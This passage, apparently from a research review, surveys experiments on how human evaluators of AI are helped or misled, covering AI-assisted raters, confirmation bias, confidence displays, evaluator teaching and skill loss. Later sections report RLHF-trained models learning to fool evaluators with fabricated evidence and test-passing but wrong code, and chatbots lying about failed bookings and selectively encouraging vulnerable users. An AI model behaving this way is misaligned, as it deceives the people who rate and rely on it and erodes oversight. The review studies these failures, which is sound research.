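Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display and took a majority vote for each sentence. Combining those votes with the AI's judgments gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study. But this time people from the earlier experiments could take part, and there was no unassisted group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from more experienced raters.

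### Better raters, and a display that began to hurt

In a third wave, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right on 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters in the second wave. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly fewer than unassisted raters.

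Simple arithmetic shows why the same display could do more harm to better raters. Suppose a rater adopts the AI's verdict on a share f of the sentences, chosen at random, and judges the rest alone. If u is the rater's unassisted accuracy and the AI is right 60.5% of the time, the rater's accuracy is

f × 60.5% + (1 − f) × u.

If a rater copied the AI on 30% of the sentences, accuracy would fall by about two points for a rater who scores 67.3% unassisted and by about four points for one who scores 74.1%. The second drop matches the third-wave result. The formula leaves out anything the rater learns from the AI's sources, and that learning may explain why the full display did not reduce overall accuracy in the second wave. Better raters would need that help less and lose more accuracy by copying.

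Either practice or self-selection could explain why the raters did better in the third wave. By then they had more experience, both with this task and with similar ones from other teams. But the study was open to the whole pool, and the people who chose to take part again may have been the better raters. For example, if half the original raters were right 67.5% of the time and the other half 82.7%, their average would be 75.1%. If only the better half came back, the average would rise to 82.7% without anyone improving.

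The number of participants does not rule this out. About 470 people took part in each third-wave experiment, nearly the same as in the first wave, but roughly 800 had been active in the pool during the second. Raters also searched the web, and search tools may have improved between waves. Jain and colleagues call the later raters "higher performing" and attribute the rise to practice, but they did not report how the same individuals scored in different waves. Either that comparison or one between returning raters and newcomers in the third wave would largely settle the matter.

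The size of the rise also depends on the measure. Majority votes among several raters were 85.8% accurate in the third wave. The paper gives their first-wave accuracy as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, so the improvement was either about five points or about one. The two waves also collected different numbers of ratings per sentence. The accuracy of individual ratings, which rose by 7.6 points, is the better comparison.

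Someone choosing a display may not care whether practice or selection produced the better raters, because the old display would not suit them either way. The difference is crucial, however, to knowing whether working with a learner changes its evaluators. Many of the raters had used the AI's help in the second wave, and the later scores show no sign that this eroded their skill. But if weaker raters left the pool, that could have hidden a loss of skill among those who stayed.

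### Research that confirms a wrong answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving people time to check an AI's verdict helps keep it from misleading them. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers.

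Participants first gave their own estimate of which answer was right. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. The instructions described the model's answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answers, on average, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Some participants said they became surer that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" after failing to understand a legal question.

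Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose someone is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and their research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find no problem, their confidence should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%.

When the research does expose a wrong answer, participants' confidence in that answer should fall to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. Less effective research would produce a smaller fall, but someone who weighs evidence correctly should not, on average, become surer of wrong answers. The participants did, so they probably gave too much weight to searches that found nothing.

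This result calls for caution because the model was wrong on only 12 of the questions, misleading web pages about a few of them could have affected the average, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they did not trust it blindly. Because the model was usually right, trusting it more brought their estimates closer to the truth overall.

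Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for the model. For the answers the model had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

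The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a second wave of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Researching the questions still made them more confident in wrong answers. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73% correct, much like the people who had seen one, but their individual scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the model's answer moved everyone's accuracy towards the model's own 75%, which would help weaker participants and hold back stronger ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

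In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. The model was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly, while people who only chatted with it were right on 69%. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right on 73%, and they did better specifically on the questions the model had got wrong. Two-sided arguments also avoided over-reliance in DeepMind's study, but they did not help when the AI was right. Raters who saw them scored 64.9% on the difficult sentences, slightly below the unassisted group, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues note that the two-sided display had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading.

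Neither GPT model learned during these experiments. If a developer had used the final answers as training data, the research step would have made some wrong labels look more trustworthy, because the evaluators had become more confident in them after checking.

### Exaggerated confidence as help and as manipulation

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's final decisions, which is a reason not to always show its true confidence. They used data from thousands of interactions to train a model that predicts how people take up AI advice, and then used its predictions to adjust the confidence that the AI displayed. They confirmed the result on four tasks with images, text and tabular data, involving hundreds of participants.

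This can happen when people give good advice too little weight. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 44% of the questions, and the AI is right in about three quarters of those disagreements. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a share s of them, the person's final accuracy is

60% + 20% × s.

Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements is right 66% of the time. If they switch in 80% because the AI shows a higher confidence figure, they are right 76% of the time, even though the AI's advice is the same.

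If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 60%, the same persuasion lowers the person's accuracy from 74% to 64%. Exaggeration therefore helps only where the AI is right more often than the person when they disagree. The human raters were more reliable on DeepMind's difficult sentences, so exaggeration would probably have lowered their accuracy there.

The method's predictions about people can be used to manipulate them as easily as to help them. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the predictions to improve people's decisions, but a developer, or a training process that rewards approval, could use them to find the display that wins the most approval. Both goals favour displaying high confidence when the AI's answer is right. They diverge when the answer is probably wrong, because a system meant to help should then display low confidence, while one optimised for approval still gains by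 displaying high confidence. Auditors should therefore examine the confidence a system displays on its mistakes, since an overall measure of exaggeration would not distinguish the two kinds of system.

A developer needs cases with known answers to optimise people's accuracy, but can optimise approval using only the evaluators' clicks.

Even helpful exaggeration has drawbacks that may not show up in a test of immediate decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted both the accuracy of people's final decisions and their confidence in them as part of performance. But if people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence, as the income-prediction experiment suggests, they could stay more confident even without the advice that justified it. People who discover the exaggeration might also discount every figure the AI shows, including the accurate ones.

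### Training people's confidence in themselves

Another approach corrects people's confidence in their own judgment instead of changing what the AI displays. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) also used income predictions in *Are You Really Sure?*. In one experiment, 241 people made predictions without an AI. One group had to consider why their predictions might be wrong, another could bet on them, and a third first made 20 practice predictions with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. A fourth group did none of these.

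All three exercises (considering the opposite, betting and practising with feedback) made people more accurate than the group that did no exercise. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback also improved calibration, while betting had no clear effect on it. People found considering the opposite the most demanding exercise. The group that did no exercise was the least accurate, but its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs.

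The researchers then tested the feedback training with 117 people who received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Trained participants rejected correct advice less often than those without the training, but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their final decisions were more accurate, though much of the improvement was already present in their initial predictions, which were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. The training included 20 extra cases with the correct answers, so practice at predicting incomes may account for part of this gain.

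Training also made people more likely to side with whichever party was more confident when they disagreed with the AI. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong. When its confidence was misleading, trained people made more errors than untrained ones. Ma and colleagues expect the benefit to outweigh the harm if the AI is well calibrated, because misleading cases will then be less common. If a learning system had come to exaggerate its confidence because that won approval, the same training could make evaluators easier to mislead.

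## Experiments on teaching evaluators

Ma and colleagues' exercises mainly targeted people's self-confidence. Other researchers have tried to improve people's judgments by choosing what they practise on, and a few have tested whether the improvement lasts once the machine is removed.

### Choosing examples that correct a mistaken rule

In *machine teaching*, an algorithm that has the right answers picks the examples from which a person will learn most, whereas active learning picks those from which a machine will learn most. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) used machine teaching on crowd workers, who label images online for small payments. The method needs correct labels only for a small teaching set, and workers who learn the rule from that set can label the other images.

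To choose examples, the algorithm needs a model of how a worker learns. Singla and colleagues assume that a worker holds one rule at a time, such as "insects with big heads belong to this species". If the correct label for an example fits the rule, the worker keeps it. If not, the worker jumps to a rule at random, and is less likely to pick one that has already made bad mistakes. The probability that the worker holds rule h is proportional to

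P₀(h) × the product of 1 / (1 + e^(α·|h(x)|)) over every example x that h gets wrong.

P₀(h) is the rule's initial probability, |h(x)| is how confidently it classifies the example, and α sets how strongly workers react to mistakes.

Suppose a worker is equally likely to start with the right rule or a wrong one. If the wrong rule narrowly misclassifies an example, so that α·|h(x)| is 0.5, the probability that the worker holds that rule drops from 50% to 27%. If the rule confidently misclassifies the example, so that α·|h(x)| is 4, the probability drops to 2%. Workers therefore learn much more from an example that their wrong rule confidently misclassifies than from a borderline one. Uncertainty sampling sends people cases that are borderline for the machine, and people will learn well from these only if the cases happen to clearly contradict their mistaken rules.

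The algorithm, STRICT, builds its lesson one example at a time, always adding the one that most discredits the wrong rules. Finding the shortest possible lesson is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Singla and colleagues prove that STRICT's lesson is longer than the shortest lesson that meets a stricter accuracy target by at most a logarithmic factor.

An experiment tested STRICT's teaching examples with 1,600 workers on three tasks: telling apart two invented insects, separating butterflies from moths, and spotting an endangered woodpecker. Workers guessed the label of each teaching example and then saw the correct one. Afterwards they classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback. On all three tasks, workers who had practised with STRICT's examples made significantly fewer errors than those who had not practised.

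STRICT's advantage over other ways of choosing examples is less certain. The p-value for the comparison with random examples was 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers, so the experiments give better evidence that practice with feedback helps than that selecting the examples adds much. STRICT clearly beat an older algorithm on the woodpeckers. The older algorithm began with hard examples because it assumes that people abandon a wrong rule for good after one counterexample, whereas STRICT began with easy ones.

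The test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasted. The researchers had also removed images that didn't fit the target rule, so nobody practised on exceptions. They prepared the lessons in advance, and no AI learned from the workers' test answers. Teaching this way with an active learner would be harder, because the learner selects cases whose answers it doesn't have. Those cases can become lessons only if someone later establishes the right answers and shows them to the evaluator.

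### Teaching people when to rely on a model

People who work with an AI also need to know where it is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a short onboarding to teach this. They assume that a person who meets a new case recalls similar ones from the onboarding and repeats what worked. Their algorithm therefore selects examples that each represent a group of cases in which it is best to trust the AI, or best not to.

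Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the help of a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. In each of nine teaching examples, they gave an answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson, ideally a topic and whether the AI was good at it. They then got 15 questions without feedback. They could answer each one themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. A comparison group had no teaching examples but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

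The two groups, of 50 people each, scored almost the same overall, at 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct one. Onboarding seems to have helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, since they scored 67.6 on those questions, against 57.6 for the comparison group. They did worse on the questions they left to the AI, scoring 50.7 against 57.8. The AI would have scored 46.7 by answering everything, so their choice of what to hand over was only slightly better than chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to the onboarding, though, because the comparison group had the large advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

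Half the participants wrote down the right lessons, and they scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The first group may have been better readers. Even they scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over, so they often failed to follow their notes, which stayed on the screen throughout.

The simulated AI did not change during the experiment. Mozannar and colleagues note that people must update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes, but they leave that problem to future work. It is the main problem for anyone evaluating a system that keeps learning. If retraining fixes the AI's weakness in music and creates one in politics, an evaluator who relies on what they learned before the retraining will raise false alarms about music and miss errors about politics.

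### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Christiano and colleagues built their reward model on the assumption that people compare two clips by the total reward in each. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call this total the *partial return*. An alternative assumption is that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. Researchers usually look for the assumption that best describes people's preferences, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to express preferences that match a chosen assumption.

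Their participants judged clips of a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and scores −3. In the other, it collects a coin in three moves, scores −2 and ends up 11 moves from the goal. The standard formula predicts that someone who judges by partial return will choose the coin clip 73% of the time. Someone who judges by regret will choose the direct route 95% of the time, because the detour lowers the best possible final score by three points. An algorithm that assumed partial return would infer from the second person's answers that they dislike coins.

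The researchers tried three interventions: displaying each clip's partial return or regret beside it, teaching people to calculate one of these quantities, and rewording the question. The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret. The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended assumption better than a control group's.

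| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Better fit | Better fit |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Better fit | Better fit |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Better fit | No change |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly better fit | No significant change |

The display was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these quantities would already have the reward function and wouldn't need anyone's preferences. Teaching is more practical, but the lesson on regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second set of rules tired people. Participants taught about regret reported more trouble concentrating. People also tend to follow regret without any teaching, which left less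 room for improvement. In a version of the game with random teleportation, rewording the question to encourage a third assumption significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

This conformity could count as competence if it helped the algorithm learn what people value. In most of the experiments it did help, and the learned reward functions led to near-optimal play more often. But the algorithm learned a worse reward function from people who had learned to calculate partial return than from the control group, even though their answers followed partial return closely. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the true rewards ambiguous.

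Even where the algorithm learned more, the participants had not become better at recognising good driving. They had all learned the scoring rules beforehand, and the interventions changed how they turned those rules into answers. This is much like an examiner learning a marking scheme. The skill is useful and makes different examiners' marks comparable, but a scheme can also require examiners to ignore something that matters. An evaluator told to judge only immediate outcomes must favour the coin clip, even if they can see that the vehicle is heading the wrong way.

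In real rating work, nobody can look up the evaluator's true standard. If ratings start to fit the reward model better, the evaluators may be expressing their values more clearly, or they may have stopped mentioning values that the model can't represent. A developer who judged the evaluators' training by fit alone would count both as success. In these experiments, the algorithm learned from people's answers only after they had given them all, so they never judged new clips showing its mistakes.

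### People who know they are training an AI

Evaluators can change their behavior without being taught, just from hearing what their answers are for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200–300 participants each and sums of $1 to $6. Participants who heard that their decisions would teach an AI to play were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

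These participants adopted a stricter standard of fairness. They did not become more or less accurate, because there is no correct amount of unfairness to tolerate. A developer might want this change if people's ideas about how an AI should behave are better than their own habits. But the ratings people give for training may not predict what they would accept as users. Because the effect persists, an evaluator who has just been training an AI may also apply the stricter standard in a test that has nothing to do with training. It is unclear whether the effect extends to questions of fact, since an evaluator who wants an AI to be honest has no obvious reason to call a true sentence false.

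### Practice with a chatbot, tests without one

None of these studies shows that people can do more on their own weeks later. Schools have better evidence on that, because they set exams. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the quality of the work someone produces with AI from the change in what they can do without it:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ and K₁ are a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use. The first quantity can rise while the second falls.

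*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. A control group had only their notes and textbooks, a second group had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot that gave hints but not solutions. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch.

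Pupils with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice, but only about as well as the control group on the exam. The tutor therefore avoided the loss, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* stresses that it did not improve exam results. A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked both chatbots above the textbook.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster. (Both studies describe their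 main loss as 17%, but for the pupils this is relative to the control group's score, while for the programmers it is a share of the total marks.)

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault in code, the skill an evaluator of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin believe this is how they learned. Programmers with the assistant rated their own learning lower and had some sense of what they had missed.

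How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven programmers who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or fix their mistakes averaged 24%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

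The pupils and programmers in these experiments were learning something new, and those with AI learned less than they would have without it. Neither experiment shows deskilling, which is the loss of skills already mastered. Experienced evaluators risk deskilling, while new ones may never acquire the skills at all, just as a trainee endoscopist who has always had AI to point out polyps may never learn to spot them. In both experiments, the AI did not learn from its users.

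### Experts with superhuman teachers

World-class experts can also learn from machines. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that grandmasters lacked.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several plans, and searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger in the plan it chose than in those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and tried to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero using positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if that version also improved on new positions. Finally, they discarded concepts that described human games just as well as AlphaZero's own games.

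Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no explanation or name for the ideas behind them, and tried new puzzles. All four improved, and together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

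The study had four players and no control group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas.

In this study, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. But agreement with the learner would be a poor measure of evaluators whose job is to catch its mistakes, because teaching them with the learner's answers would raise their agreement whether or not those answers were right.

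The largest body of evidence on experts comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, professionals played better moves and more moves that nobody had recorded before. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites other research in which Go players' decisions began to improve when a free superhuman program came out in 2017. They improved by about two percentage points within two years, and younger players gained more.

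These studies are observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the improvement. Shin and colleagues write that AI "may have improved" the players' decisions. In a separate study by Shin's team, which *Computers and chess masters* also cites, Go players serving in the Korean army without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes coincidence less likely, although army life could also have held the soldiers back.

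Because a program scored the moves, a player could also score better by memorising openings the program rated highly. Shin and colleagues argue that players not only copied the program but also reasoned better. In either case, the improvement appeared in games that professionals played without a program's help, whereas the pupils' practice scores did not measure unaided performance.

### Feedback, effort and who does the work

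The successful methods had people commit to a judgment before they saw the answer. Singla's workers guessed each label first, and the grandmasters attempted each puzzle before studying its solution. The pupils and programmers who gained least could get an answer without first attempting the problem themselves.

Fan reviews further trials that fit this explanation. In one, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In a group of trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unassisted performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had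 used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

Fan also identifies the main weakness of these trials, which is that they randomly assigned people to an AI tool or a type of feedback, but none randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Keener people may ask for more explanations and would have learned more anyway. More effort isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who received direct advice, apparently because novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts. The trial measured revision, not lasting skill, but its result is a reason not to simply withhold help from new evaluators.

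Feedback is the condition that ordinary rating work is least likely to meet. An evaluator who accepts or rejects outputs makes many judgments but seldom finds out which were wrong. DeepMind's raters scored higher in later waves, but either practice or selection could explain this, so it doesn't show that rating work alone teaches people. The answers also have to come from a source other than the learner, such as experts or tests of whether the code works.

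A test without AI is equally necessary, but it is hard to keep participants from using AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people in the no-AI groups used it anyway, some of them after explicit warnings. The researchers had to change platforms and record participants' screens. The timing of the test also matters. In a trial of 120 people that Fan cites, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

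An experiment on evaluators could meet all these conditions by randomly assigning some to judge each output before seeing the AI's verdict and others to see the verdict first, showing both groups the independently established answers, and testing everyone without AI a month later. The groups would differ only in whether the evaluator or the AI judged first, so the experiment would directly test the explanation that the existing trials only suggest.

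## Experiments in which humans and learners adapt to each other

Even the experiments that come closest to testing the full loop between learner and evaluator mostly test only part of it. Researchers typically train a system on some people's responses, stop the training, and then see how other people respond to the trained system.

### Outputs that became harder to judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of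 the model had produced an output.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated earlier human judgments of similar answers, and the other learned from general preferences on ChatbotArena, a site where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

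| | Reading, similar judgments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but the share of their wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and 18.3 in programming. In the first setup, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

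The evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than just more lenient. Missed errors and false alarms both count as wrong judgments, but an extra missed error adds an approval and an extra false alarm removes one. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, the rise in each can therefore be calculated from the changes in wrong judgments and approvals. In the first setup, the 15.6-point rise in wrong judgments consists of 10.8 points of missed errors and 4.8 points of false alarms. In the other two setups, false alarms barely changed, whereas greater leniency alone would have reduced them.

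The evaluators' d′ fell because RLHF training made the model's wrong outputs look more like right ones, not because the evaluators had lost skill. The comparison is between two sets of outputs, not between the same people at two times. Most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs (71% and 76% of them in the two reading setups, and 90% in programming). They did not try less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

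After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

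When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, because the models were small and are now long out of date. The reading model, Llama 2, can take in about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, but the passages averaged about 5,000, so it often couldn't have seen the whole passage. This made it harder to earn reward by finding the right answer.

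The evaluators' own judgments did not train the models, so the experiment stopped short of a second round.

### Learning which users to mislead

A learner that can recognise individual users can mislead only some of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models, not people, played the users.

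In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, a therapy-style conversation, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

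Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and advise the rest properly. It could tell them apart because the user descriptions suggested who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the effect also appeared with less obvious cues. Nearly all users would have disapproved if the chatbot had encouraged everyone, so the training favoured distinguishing between the two groups.

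This behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not distinguish the targeted chatbot from the original. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

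Paid evaluators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will rate its output. Williams and colleagues note that this protection disappears if evaluators chat with the model themselves. An agent that asks its regular user to approve each action has even more information about the person evaluating it.

One setting also let the chatbot change how a user would later rate it. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks and nudged users towards trying it. This resembles the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but the researchers programmed the users' reactions and call the setup unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps of conversation did not produce more harmful behavior than training over one or two.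 The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so it remains unclear how much a longer horizon matters.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increased real users' trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. This result supports the simulation's assumption about what users reward, but not its finding about targeting.

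### A small bias that grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" for 53% of them. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

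The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. People were right only 63% of the time, so the faces poorly predicted their answers. A network that can't predict individual answers can still gain accuracy by favouring the more common one. In the extreme case, Glickman and Sharot gave the network random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When they gave it correct labels, altering just enough to create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. This suggests a risk for active learning, which selects cases where a model's predictions are uncertain. If people also answer those cases inconsistently, a small bias in their labels could grow more than it would on clear cases.

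In the last stage, new participants first judged faces on their own and, after some practice, showed no bias. Then, for each of 300 sets of faces, they gave an answer, saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both the source of the other answer and what participants were told about that source, with 50 people in each condition.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | How often they switched when it disagreed | Own "more sad" answers |
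|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% in the last block |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 55.3% in the last block |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% in the last block |
| People | People | 11.3% | 51.5% on average, no significant change |

The last column counts the answers people gave before seeing the other answer for that set, so they were not simply copying it. In the first condition, the share rose from 50.7% in the first block with the AI to 61.4% in the last. Both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" contributed to the effect.

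This is a shift in criterion, and it may do little harm to accuracy. Suppose someone is right 63% of the time with no bias, and then starts answering "more sad" 61% of the time without becoming worse at telling the sets apart. Under signal detection theory, their accuracy drops only to about 62.5%, because the extra errors on happy sets are mostly offset by extra correct answers on sad ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change.

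A second experiment tested whether a better AI would improve people's judgment. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When its estimates were about 25 points too high, theirs rose by about two points. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, both changes grew over five blocks of trials. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers' measures showed no greater influence.

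This improvement may be ordinary learning from feedback, because an algorithm that is always correct gives people the right answer after every attempt. A learner's answers would help in the same way only where the learner was reliable, and evaluators who see only those answers can't tell whether they are learning a skill or a bias.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their face experiment ran only one cycle. They trained a network on one group's answers and had a different group work with it, but did not train another network on the second group's more biased answers. A second cycle could have amplified the bias further, or people might have begun to notice that the AI was wrong.

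### Steering people through the order of events

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, deliberately trained AIs to influence people, whereas nobody designed the AI in the face experiment to do this. They first fitted a neural network to earlier participants' choices, so that it could predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened to them in the task. They then used this network as a simulated person, trained a second AI, the adversary, to steer its choices, and tested the adversary on new people.

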